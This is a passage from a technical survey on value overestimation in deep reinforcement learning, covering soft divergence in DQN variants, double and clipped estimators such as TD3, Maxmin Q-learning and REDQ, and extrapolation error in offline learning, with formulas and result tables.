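Obtained returns reveal overestimation but not unsupported value. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues, with different co-authors, used a simple upper limit to detect part of the unsupported value. Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ no return can be larger in size than

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

The researchers used the term soft divergence for estimates above 100 or below −100. Any estimate above 100 is partly unsupported by reward, whatever the policy. The test misses most smaller errors because realistic values are usually far below 100, which an agent could reach only by earning a reward at every step. Because the researchers recorded the largest absolute estimate, one extreme value was enough for a run to count as soft divergence.

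The study tested every combination of four kinds of target, three lengths of multi-step return, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay memory, 336 in all. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran each combination three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth as long as the training in 2015.

Two of the targets, called target Q-learning and double Q-learning in the study, are the ones used in DQN and Double DQN. Plain Q-learning has no target network. Inverse double Q-learning chooses the action with the old copy of the network and evaluates it with the current network, so it reduces the maximization bias without stabilising the estimate in the target.

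| Target | Network that chooses | Network that evaluates | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Copy | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Copy | Copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Copy | About 10% |

These results help separate the effect of the maximum from that of feedback through shared parameters, which earlier experiments had mixed together. Plain and inverse double Q-learning both evaluate actions with the current network, so the drop in soft divergence from 61% to 33% comes from letting a different network choose them. Double Q-learning also separates choice from evaluation, but it evaluates with the copy, and soft divergence falls to about 10%. Both causes therefore contribute, although the separation isn't perfect, because the copy and the current network share many errors.

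Estimates often climbed quickly past a million, then usually fell back below 100. None became unbounded, which the researchers checked by looking for values that the computer could no longer represent as numbers. So soft divergence in a deep network can be temporary, as it was in the two-state example with a second learnable number. But the runs were fairly short, so the results don't rule out later failures.

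### Which settings made it more common

Longer multi-step returns made soft divergence less common, as van Hasselt and colleagues had expected. With plain Q-learning, it occurred in 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% of runs with ten-step targets.

The reduction may seem surprisingly large, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimate still keeps 90% of its weight after ten steps. The zero-reward environment shows how it can arise. If the maximum adds an average excess of $c$ each time, an $n$-step target makes the value settle at

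$$\frac{\gamma^n c}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

This is $99c$ for one step but about $9.5c$ for ten, so a small reduction in the weight of the estimate removes most of the accumulated bias. However, an older policy chose the actions that produced the ten recorded rewards, so the target no longer describes the current greedy policy exactly.

With plain Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% in small networks to 67% in larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a larger network can store values more separately and so should behave more like a table. With double Q-learning, soft divergence stayed at about 10% for every size. The larger networks still achieved the best scores.

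Prioritised replay made soft divergence more common. It samples stored steps more often when their estimates were far from their targets. Stronger prioritisation moves the training data further from what the policy would visit, the same condition that caused growth in the 1990s examples. As prioritisation increased, the share of runs with soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% with plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. A common correction, which makes smaller updates for steps sampled more often, reduced the problem somewhat.

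Settings that led to soft divergence generally also led to lower scores, but this correlation doesn't establish that the high values caused the poor play. Some plain Q-learning agents had values of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this to mean that the ranking of actions was roughly preserved. The combination with the highest median score used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, even sampling and a large network, so good performance doesn't always require a double estimator if other settings limit the inflation.

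### Training two value functions

Double DQN became a standard method, but it used only part of Double Q-learning. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (the current title of the paper cited earlier for its definition of overestimation), Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that Double DQN left out the second trained value function and the rule that each experience updates only one of the two. Double DQN trains a single function and evaluates actions with a delayed copy, which has most of the same errors.

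As expected, the bias persisted when Nagarajan and colleagues trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. They found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent's final score was 0. They measured it by letting an almost greedy policy play, averaging the value estimates for the actions it took, and subtracting the average discounted return that followed. Unlike the 2015 comparison, theirs used returns from the same policy that the estimates describe.

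Their algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, restores the missing second function. It uses one network with two sets of outputs, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which share the hidden layers. Each has its own target copy, marked with a minus sign. To update $Q_1$, the algorithm lets the copy of $Q_1$ choose the next action and the copy of $Q_2$ evaluate it:

$$r + \gamma\,Q_2^-\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_1^-(s',a')\big).$$

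The update for $Q_2$ swaps the two roles. Both copies stay fixed between refreshes, so the targets do too, whereas in Double DQN the chosen action can change after every update. To stabilise training further, Nagarajan and colleagues updated the network half as often as Double DQN and refreshed the copies after twice as many steps.

Deep Double Q-learning still overestimated in general, but less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, and it scored higher in 47. Its aggregate score, an average over the middle half of the human-normalised results, was 31% higher. In Seaquest the final score rose from about 6,400 to 19,600, while in H.E.R.O. it fell from about 27,200 to 18,300.

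The lower update rate doesn't explain all of this. Double DQN scored about the same when Nagarajan and colleagues halved its update rate. When they doubled the rate for Deep Double Q-learning on 11 games, its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Some overestimation remains because the two functions share hidden layers, and an error in those layers can raise an action's estimate in both. Nagarajan and colleagues tested two versions with less sharing.

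| Version | Estimation error | Aggregate score relative to Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden layers | Usually too high | +31% |
| Fewer shared layers | Lower, often too low | +32% |
| Two separate networks | Lowest, often too low | +23% |

Separate networks are closest to the original algorithm and, like it, tend to underestimate. They also have the smallest gain in score. Sharing layers may help because training each function improves the features the other uses, though it also makes their errors more alike.

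The functions also share data, because Nagarajan and colleagues drew a separate batch for each function but took both from the same replay memory. The agent adds eight new steps for every batch of 32 that each function receives, so each function trains on a stored step about four times before the memory discards it. Nearly every step therefore trains both functions, whereas the original algorithm uses each step to train only one.

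On the same 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues tried enforcing that rule with two half-size memories, one for each function. Overestimation fell substantially. With shared layers it came closer to zero, and scores dropped slightly. The estimates fell even further with separate networks, but the agents played much worse. The researchers suggest that networks trained on different data have to generalise better, and that sharing layers makes this easier.

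## From 2018: Taking the lowest of several estimates

Researchers designed double estimators for agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller. A robot that chooses how much force to apply at each joint has a continuous range of actions, so it has no list to take a maximum over. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that such agents still overestimate the values of their actions and that existing remedies helped little. The paper's own remedy, a target that uses the lower of two estimates, became standard. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether its benefits still outweigh its drawbacks.

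### How a policy overestimates without a maximum

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The critic estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action. The actor takes in a state and outputs an action, $\pi(s)$. The algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor's weights so that its action moves towards higher estimates. The critic's target is $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, which contains no maximum.

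The bias can arise even when the critic is right on average. Suppose every action in some state is worth 0, and the actor currently outputs the action 0. With equal chance, the critic estimates the value of every action $a$ as $a$, or of every action as $-a$, so its estimates are right on average and exactly right for the current action. The actor then moves its action by 0.1 in the direction of higher estimates, to 0.1 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. In both cases the critic's estimate for the new action is 0.1, while the true value is 0. If fresh errors kept adding this 0.1 to every target, they would sustain an estimated value of 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$ without any reward.

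The general argument compares two small updates of equal size from the same policy. One follows the critic and gives $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the true value function, which the agent doesn't know, and gives $\pi_{\text{true}}$. If the steps are small enough, each update does at least as well as the other on the function it follows. Averaged over states, this gives

$$Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s)) \ge Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s)).$$

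The middle inequality is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Under this assumption, the chain shows that the critic's estimate for the updated policy is at least as high as the true value. The excess may be tiny, but Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned about its effect over many updates, because bootstrapping can accumulate small excesses and an inflated estimate for a poor action trains the actor to choose that action.

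### Measurements, and why Double DQN's fix failed

They measured the effect in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a leading method of this type, on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Over a million training steps, they compared the average estimate for 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high in both tasks.

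Another test on the hopper helps separate the actor's effect from that of the critic's own feedback. Fujimoto and colleagues removed the target networks, so every update immediately changed the next targets. With a fixed policy, the estimates fluctuated more but settled at similar values. When the actor kept learning from the critic, they diverged. So although bootstrapping with shared parameters was enough to cause divergence in the two-state example, divergence in this task also required a policy that kept moving towards the critic's errors.

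In the actor-critic equivalent of Double DQN, the current actor chooses the action and an older copy of the critic evaluates it. But in these experiments the copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, and the actor changed slowly too. The copy therefore shared most of the errors that had already drawn the actor towards overvalued actions, and the method overestimated values about as much as DDPG did.

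Fujimoto and colleagues also tried the original Double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, where each critic's target used the other critic's estimate. This worked better but left some overestimation, because the critics learned from the same replay memory and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic's estimate for the first actor's action was even higher than the first critic's, which was probably already too high.

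### The clipped target

Their solution was to use whichever estimate is lower:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1^-(s',\pi^-(s')),\; Q_2^-(s',\pi^-(s'))\big),$$

where the minus signs mark the slowly updated copies. If the estimates are 3 and 0.5, the target uses 0.5. If they are 3 and 4, Double Q-learning would use 4, but the clipped target uses 3. It can therefore never be higher than the ordinary target computed from the first critic.

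To save computation, a single actor is trained using only the first critic, and both critics train on the same batches towards the same target. The critics differ only because they start from different random weights. Taking the minimum does not remove an error that both critics share, so if both estimates are 3 too high, the target is also too high.

In a table, clipped double Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ under nearly the same conditions as Double Q-learning. Both tables move towards the same target, so each update multiplies the difference between them by $1-\alpha$. Once the difference is gone, taking the minimum changes nothing. (If errors never fade, the method can have several fixed points, like the double estimator.)

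The full algorithm is called TD3, for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. It uses the clipped target and updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics' errors can shrink before the actor changes. It also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, which trains the critics to give similar actions similar values. This reduces narrow, false peaks in the value estimates that the actor might otherwise move towards.

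Fujimoto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table gives the return at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The two double-estimator versions keep TD3's other changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the clipped target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning target instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
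| Double DQN target instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

In the paper that introduced the clipped target, its effect varied by task. Removing it lowered the return by more than 40% in Hopper and Walker2d and by 80% in Ant, but raised it slightly in HalfCheetah. When the researchers instead added only the clipped target to their tuned version of DDPG, the return rose from 564 to 3,819 in Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 in HalfCheetah.

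### How many estimates to take the lowest of

Two is not the only possible number of estimates. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, returned to agents with a list of actions and calculated how the bias depends on the number. Their method keeps $N$ estimates of every action's value. For each action it takes the lowest of the $N$, and the target then uses the highest of these minimums:

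$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i} Q^i(s',a').$$

As in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis, suppose that $M$ actions are equally good and that all errors are independent and uniform between $-e$ and $e$. Rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. The lowest of $N$ errors exceeds $u$ with probability $(1-u)^N$, so the highest of $M$ such minimums stays below $u$ with probability $(1-(1-u)^N)^M$. Its average is $1 - t$, where

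$$t = \int_0^1 (1-v^N)^M\,dv = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \frac{k}{k + 1/N}.$$

Undoing the rescaling gives an average bias of $e(1-2t)$ before discounting. For $N = 1$, the product $t$ is $1/(M+1)$, and the result is the 1993 formula.

With five actions and $e = 1$, the bias goes from positive to negative as the number of estimates reaches about three. The last column shows the bias multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, which is the value that learning would settle at if every reward were 0.

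| Number of estimates | Average bias | Settled value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | 66 |
| 2 | +0.26 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −17 |

A second estimate removes most of the unsupported value, but 26 remains. A fourth makes the agent predict a loss that will never come.

Taking the lowest of three estimates removes the bias only when five actions are equally good. With two such actions, the bias would be −0.29 and the value would settle at −28. With ten, the bias would be +0.19 and the value would settle at +19. The number of nearly tied actions differs from state to state, so no single $N$ removes the bias everywhere.

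If the agent divides its experience among the estimates, adding more also leaves less data for each. Lan and colleagues showed that $N$ must then be at least 8 for the minimum to vary less than a single estimate trained on all the data. But dividing the data eight ways makes each estimate's errors about 2.8 times as large. With five actions, the minimum would have a bias of −1.5 times the original $e$, more than twice the size of the overestimation it replaced. Under these assumptions, eight estimates would be unbiased only with roughly 160 equally good actions.

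Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin Q-learning on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added random noise to the usual reward of −1 per step. With little noise, Maxmin Q-learning performed about as well as Q-learning and Double Q-learning. As the noise grew, it still performed well, while the other methods became much less stable.

### Choosing the action before taking the minimum

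Maxmin Q-learning and TD3 both use a minimum, but apply it at different points. For example, two actions might have estimates of 3 and 1 in one set and 0.5 and 2 in the other. Maxmin Q-learning first finds the lower estimate for each action, 0.5 and 1, and then uses the higher of these, 1. TD3's clipped target fixes the action first. If the action is chosen using the first set, it is the one with an estimate of 3, and the target uses its lower estimate, 0.5. With the same estimates, fixing the action first can never give a higher result than Maxmin Q-learning, because Maxmin Q-learning takes the highest of all the minimums.

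The difference changes the sign of the bias. Suppose the errors are independent, as before, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in the first critic. On the rescaled range, both that estimate's error and the second critic's error exceed $z$ with probability $(1-z^M)(1-z)$. Integrating this and undoing the rescaling gives an average bias of

$$-\frac{2e}{(M+1)(M+2)}.$$

With five actions and $e = 1$, the bias is about −0.05, whereas Maxmin with two estimates has a bias of +0.26. If the policy's choice is independent of the errors, the bias is $-e/3$, which accumulates to −33 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A real actor falls between these cases, because it moves towards high estimates in small steps and rarely finds the highest one.

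Both calculations assume that the critics' errors are independent. If the critics had identical errors and the policy picked the highest estimate, the bias would be +0.67, the same as with one critic. TD3's critics share their data and targets, so how pessimistic the estimates are depends on how much the critics still disagree.

*Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (Jiang, Xie and Yang, 2022) traced part of the underestimation to this separation of choice and evaluation. The action that looks best in one set may have a low estimate in the other, and taking a minimum can only lower the result further. Their method shortlists the $K$ actions with the highest estimates in the evaluating set, then uses the other set to choose among them. They proved that a shorter list reduces the underestimation. With a list of one, however, the method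 uses the same set to choose and evaluate, which brings back the upward bias.

### Ensembles, truncation and limits on the return

Later methods adjust the amount of pessimism more finely. Randomised ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, typically keeps ten critics. For each update, it draws two at random and uses the lower estimate. The actor is trained on the average of all ten. If the errors are independent and the action is fixed, the lowest of all ten estimates would be too low by $0.82e$ on average, but the lower of a random pair is too low by only $0.33e$. A designer can therefore add critics without adding pessimism. Averaging ten critics with independent errors also reduces the typical error in the actor's training signal to about a third. Neither the random draw nor the averaging removes an error that all ten critics share.

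Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced truncated quantile critics (TQC) in 2020. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns as a list of quantiles, which are the levels the return should stay below with given probabilities. The method pools the quantiles from all the critics, discards the highest few and averages the rest to form the target. Discarding one more or one fewer quantile changes the target only slightly, which gives finer control than adding or removing a critic.

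However, the discarded quantiles may represent returns that really occur. Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and every critic predicts this perfectly. The true value is 5. If the method discards the highest 8% of the quantiles, the average of the rest is about 4.6, whereas the minimum of two perfect critics' estimates would be 5. Truncation can therefore underestimate the value when returns are random, even if the critics make no errors. And if all the critics predict a similar inflated distribution, discarding its top leaves most of the inflation in place.

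A simpler safeguard is to cap the target at the largest possible return, the limit that van Hasselt and colleagues used to detect soft divergence. The cap prevents values from growing without bound, whatever the cause, but it doesn't correct unsupported values below the limit. A designer who knew only that rewards never exceed 1 would set the limit at 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and the value of 66 in the zero-reward environment would remain. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 wouldn't help, because the limit would rise to 1,000 and the unsupported value to 666.

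Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related limit in SimbaV2, a critic design for robot control. SimbaV2 predicts a distribution over a fixed range of returns and scales the rewards so that observed returns stay within it. Without this limit, the average score over 57 tasks fell from 0.892 to 0.868, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The drop was largest in a group of easy tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to targets that moved outside the critic's range and made training fail, so the result provides little evidence about whether a limit corrects overestimation.

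### What pessimism costs

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted some underestimation because they considered it far less harmful than overestimation. A policy moves towards actions with inflated estimates but avoids actions whose estimates are too low, so underestimates should spread less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice, on the grounds that underestimation may slow improvement while overestimation can drive the actor towards "illusory high-value actions". The argument is strongest for actions that the policy can avoid. But taking the minimum also lowers the estimate for the action the policy does take, and bootstrapping passes that underestimate back to earlier states.

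Taking the lower estimate reduces the value most where the critics disagree most, which tends to be where the agent has little experience. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and each critic's error is at most 0.1 in either direction, while an unfamiliar action is worth 5.5 and each error is at most 3. If the errors are independent and uniform, the lower estimate averages 4.97 for the familiar action and 4.5 for the unfamiliar one. The agent keeps choosing the familiar action and may never collect the data that would correct its estimate of the other. Fujimoto and colleagues counted this preference for well-known states as an advantage because it leads to safer updates. It is also a natural choice for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new, but it can be a handicap for an agent that still needs to explore.

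Lan and colleagues showed that either overestimation or underestimation can help, using a version of Sutton and Barto's example in which going left leads to state B and its noisy rewards. When these rewards averaged −0.1, underestimation helped, and Double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to go right. When they averaged +0.1, going left was correct, and Q-learning learned fastest because its inflated estimates drew it towards B, while Double Q-learning learned a poor policy. Maxmin Q-learning made progress towards the right policy in both cases. A designer who doesn't know whether the noisy parts of an environment are good or bad can't tell in advance which bias will help.

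### Whether clipping still helps

By 2024, many agents combined a clipped target with regularisation, which constrains a network's weights or outputs so that it fits noise less readily. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) examined which of these parts still mattered. It compared 64 versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method whose policy is partly random and whose later versions include the clipped target. Each version ran ten times on each of 14 tasks. Seven came from the DeepMind Control Suite and were mostly walking and running, and seven came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects.

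Some of the versions varied the amount of pessimism directly. With two critics, the lower estimate equals their mean minus half the difference between them, and half the difference is their standard deviation. The clipped target is therefore the case $\beta = 1$ of

$$\text{mean} - \beta \cdot \text{standard deviation},$$

and $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average. Some methods adjust $\beta$ during training. One of them, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, switches between 0 and 1 according to which setting has recently earned more reward.

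In agents that used other regularisation, making the critic pessimistic generally lowered performance, although the switching method did well on the DeepMind tasks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. The clipped target was effective in DeepMind locomotion as a whole, but it lowered performance considerably in MetaWorld and also lowered it in some individual DeepMind tasks. Other regularisation made up for this loss in Quadruped Run but not in Hopper Hop.

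Nauman and colleagues compared critics' estimates with observed returns and found that, outside the hardest tasks, overestimation was the measure most strongly associated with poor performance. Their results suggest that constraining the network is often a better way to reduce overestimation than lowering the target.

The same lead author and a partly different team then built BRO, an agent without the clipped target (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*). BRO has a critic about seven times the usual size and combines layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights and occasional resets of the whole network. Its target uses the average of the critics' estimates. It outperformed the leading alternatives on 40 tasks. Restoring the clipped target was among the most damaging changes the researchers tried, along with shrinking the critic and making fewer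 updates per step.

The table compares three versions of BRO on simulated dogs, which are especially hard to control, and shows how much BRO depends on its network design. All three use BRO's other components.

| Critic network | Average value estimate | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's own, with layer normalisation | 58 | 764 |
| Network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer amplifies signals | 154 | 74 |
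| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so the largest possible return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is again 100. Almost all of the plain network's estimate of 120,000 is therefore unsupported by any reward. The network with spectral normalisation had far lower estimates than the plain one but still earned less reward, so inflated values can't be the only problem.

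Later tests mostly suggest that whether to take the minimum or the average depends on the critic. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in many parallel simulations, using a critic without layer normalisation. Taking the minimum generally worked better than averaging, and they recommended testing both for each task. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, December 2025), much of the same team added layer normalisation to train robots with more moving joints, and averaging improved both TD3 and SAC. The resulting SAC policies controlled a real humanoid robot as it danced, lifted boxes and pushed objects.

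In other agents, taking the minimum makes little difference. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose lead author also led the work on TD3, introduces MR.Q, which trains its networks to predict rewards and next states as well as values. Removing the minimum lowered the score on five locomotion tasks by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is TD3's level. The score on the DeepMind tasks changed by 0.01 or less. The Atari score rose by 0.13, on a scale where 1 is human performance, but the uncertainty range included a decrease.

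The clearest recent result in favour of clipping comes from Döring and colleagues, who tested SAC with critics that predict distributions of returns. Their own method, which adjusts the double estimator separately in each state, improved on the ordinary double estimator in simulated robot tasks, but the clipped version performed far better than both. Predicting distributions is therefore not enough to replace pessimism.

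New agents in 2026 still differ in whether they use the clipped target. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) keeps it in an agent for robot control. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) replaces it with a weighted average of the lower and higher estimates, to make the target less conservative. With two critics, choosing the weights is another way of choosing $\beta$. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting more weight on the lower estimate moves the target towards TD3's.

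## From 2019: Values for actions the data never tried

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, so it cannot test its own high estimates as an agent that keeps acting can. This setting is attractive in robotics and healthcare, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Its main difficulty is that computing a target may require the value of an action that nobody took. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018; published at a conference in 2019) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

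### One untried action in the corridor

Take the corridor with one reward again, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that whoever gathered the data always walked down. The data then contain three steps: S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 to the bottom end with a reward of 1. A neural network still outputs an estimate for "up" in each state. Suppose this estimate is 5 in S3, where the best possible return after going up is 0.81, and 0 in the other states, and that training doesn't change these numbers.

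Training sets "down" in S3 to 1, which is correct. The target for "down" in S2 is $0.9 \cdot \max(1, 5) = 4.5$, although the true value is 0.9. "Down" in S1 then becomes 4.05 instead of 0.81. The error in the estimate for "up", an action outside the data, has spread to two actions inside the data. If that estimate had been −5, the maximum would have been 1 and all three recorded actions would have the right values.

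The greedy policy now alternates forever between going up from S3 and down from S2, and earns nothing. An agent that can act will correct its estimates by trying these moves, but the offline agent never tries them. With a step size of 1, the acting agent's first move up from S3 lowers that estimate from 5 to $0.9 \cdot 4.5 = 4.05$, and its next move down from S2 lowers the 4.5 to 3.65. Each round trip multiplies both estimates by 0.81. After eight trips, the estimate for "up" is 0.93, and the agent goes for the real reward instead.

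Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on fixed data, converges to the best values of an altered environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives its starting estimate as a reward. If the estimate for "up" in S3 started at 5, the agent would learn correct values for a corridor where that action earns a reward of 5, which the real corridor does not have.

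### No gap at any recorded step

The accounting identity equates an overestimate with the discounted total of the gaps ahead. In this example, every gap on the recorded steps is zero.

| Step | Recorded? | Estimate | Reward plus discounted next estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, down | Yes | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 |
| S2, down | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| S3, down | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S3, up | No | 5 | 4.05 | 0.95 |

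The greedy path from S2 takes the unrecorded step on every second move. The gaps along this path add up to $0.9 \cdot 0.95 \cdot (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = 4.5$, which equals the entire estimate for S2. The identity still holds, but the data include none of the steps where the gap is positive.

Any number $x$ above 1 could replace the 5. The estimates for S2 and S1 would become $0.9x$ and $0.81x$, and the recorded gaps would stay at zero. Fujimoto and colleagues proved the general version in 2022. If a policy can get from a recorded state and action to an unrecorded one, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at every recorded step, and their errors can be arbitrarily large. So no measure computed from the recorded gaps can reliably identify accurate values. A recorded estimate can also be exactly right and still have a large gap, because the estimate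 for the missing next step is wrong.

This is especially bad for methods that minimise the gap directly, such as Baird's residual gradient. They can close a gap by adjusting the untested estimate in the target, which no data constrain. The 2022 experiments comparing direct minimisation with fitted Q-evaluation, an iterative method, also used data from noisier versions of the expert policy being evaluated. The results below are for a simulated humanoid robot, with value errors as a fraction of the average true value.

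| Data | Method | Mean squared gap | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert itself | Direct minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| From the expert itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| From the noisiest version | Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| From the noisiest version | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, direct minimisation reached a gap almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation did, but its value error was six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate because it cannot adjust its targets to match its estimates, so its values for the missing actions depend on how the network generalises. This does not guarantee accurate values, and in the corridor fitted Q-evaluation would pass on the 5 like any other method.

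### The same data, a worse agent

The 2018 experiments trained DDPG, the actor-critic method that TD3 later improved on, to control the simulated one-legged hopper without ever letting it act.

| Dataset | How it arose | Outcome for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps from an agent in training, with strong exploration noise | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
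| Concurrent | Two agents learn from the same stored steps, but only one acts | Worse than the acting agent in every trial |
| Imitation | A million steps from a trained expert | Estimates quickly diverge, and the agent fails to learn |

The concurrent case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the acting agent's estimates remained stable while the other's diverged. Expert data gave such bad results because an expert rarely shows what happens after a bad action. The offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, where its estimates were high and no data corrected them.

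Training on a fixed dataset can work if the data covers enough states and actions. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random behaviour.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. The passive agent again generally did much worse than the active agent, and their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states. In about 12 games, some of the passive agent's value estimates were far too high and kept growing.

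They then computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks. The passive agent no longer overestimated relative to the active one, yet most of the performance gap remained. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the errors but didn't cause the failure by itself. Even when the passive agent started as a copy of the active one and learned only from observed returns, without bootstrapping, its play collapsed. A slightly wrong estimate for a rare action is enough to harm play if it makes that action's estimated value the highest.

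A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues is similar. Action A earns a reward of 1 in the first state and leads to the second, where action B earns no reward and leads back. The data contain only these two steps, which are the best available. An approximator that averages over recorded examples of the same action, regardless of state, has one example of each. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it therefore gives A a value of 5.26 and B a value of 4.74 in both states. Each value is correct in the state where the data recorded that action. But in the second state the agent now picks A, which earns no reward there.

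When the passive Atari agent generated 10% to 20% of its own training data, the performance gap shrank substantially, and when it generated half, the gap disappeared.

### When acting corrects slowly

However, trying an overvalued action doesn't always correct its estimate quickly. In the corridor, the first trip up from S3 earned a reward of 0 but lowered the estimate only from 5 to 4.05, because the target contained another inflated value. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) contrasts this with a one-step problem, where an agent that tries an overvalued action sees its true value and corrects the estimate. The paper calls this corrective feedback. With bootstrapping, the cause of an error may lie in a later state that the agent seldom visits, and visiting the earlier state more often doesn't remove the error.

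The example is a tree of seven states in which the agent chooses left or right at each level and receives a reward at one of four leaves. Every episode passes through the root but reaches only one leaf. The root's value is therefore updated often, using leaf estimates that have been updated much less. The approximator also treats some states alike, so a wrong update near the root can make a correct leaf value wrong.

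In small test environments, Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every possible transition, weighted by how often the agent's policies would visit it, so missing data could not explain any errors. Yet the average error sometimes rose for long periods, and in one case it settled well above zero although the network could represent the correct values. They also proved that in one family of environments with $2^H$ states, the number of update rounds needed grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$. This bound is exponential in $H$ but grows slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Going from $H = 10$ to $H = 50$ multiplies it by 68 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but by only 1.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

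Their algorithm, DisCor, trains a second network to estimate how wrong each target is likely to be and gives less weight to steps with unreliable targets. On ten robot-arm tasks learned together, its success rate was 50% higher than ordinary SAC's. Prioritised replay, which ignores how reliable the targets are, did poorly on the robot-arm tasks they tested it on. These experiments also count values that are too low as errors, so they don't establish how much of the error was value that no reward supported.

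### Using only recorded actions

An offline agent can avoid the imaginary prize by taking the maximum only over actions that the data contain for the next state. In the corridor, the only recorded action in S3 is "down", so the estimates become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the correct values. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this method, batch-constrained Q-learning, finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions if the environment is deterministic and the data include a transition from every non-terminal state they reach. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that gathered the data, and it may do better by joining good parts of different episodes.

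Randomness weakens the guarantee. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. If the data contain only one attempt, and that attempt received the 10, the method learns a value of 10 instead of the action's true average of 1.

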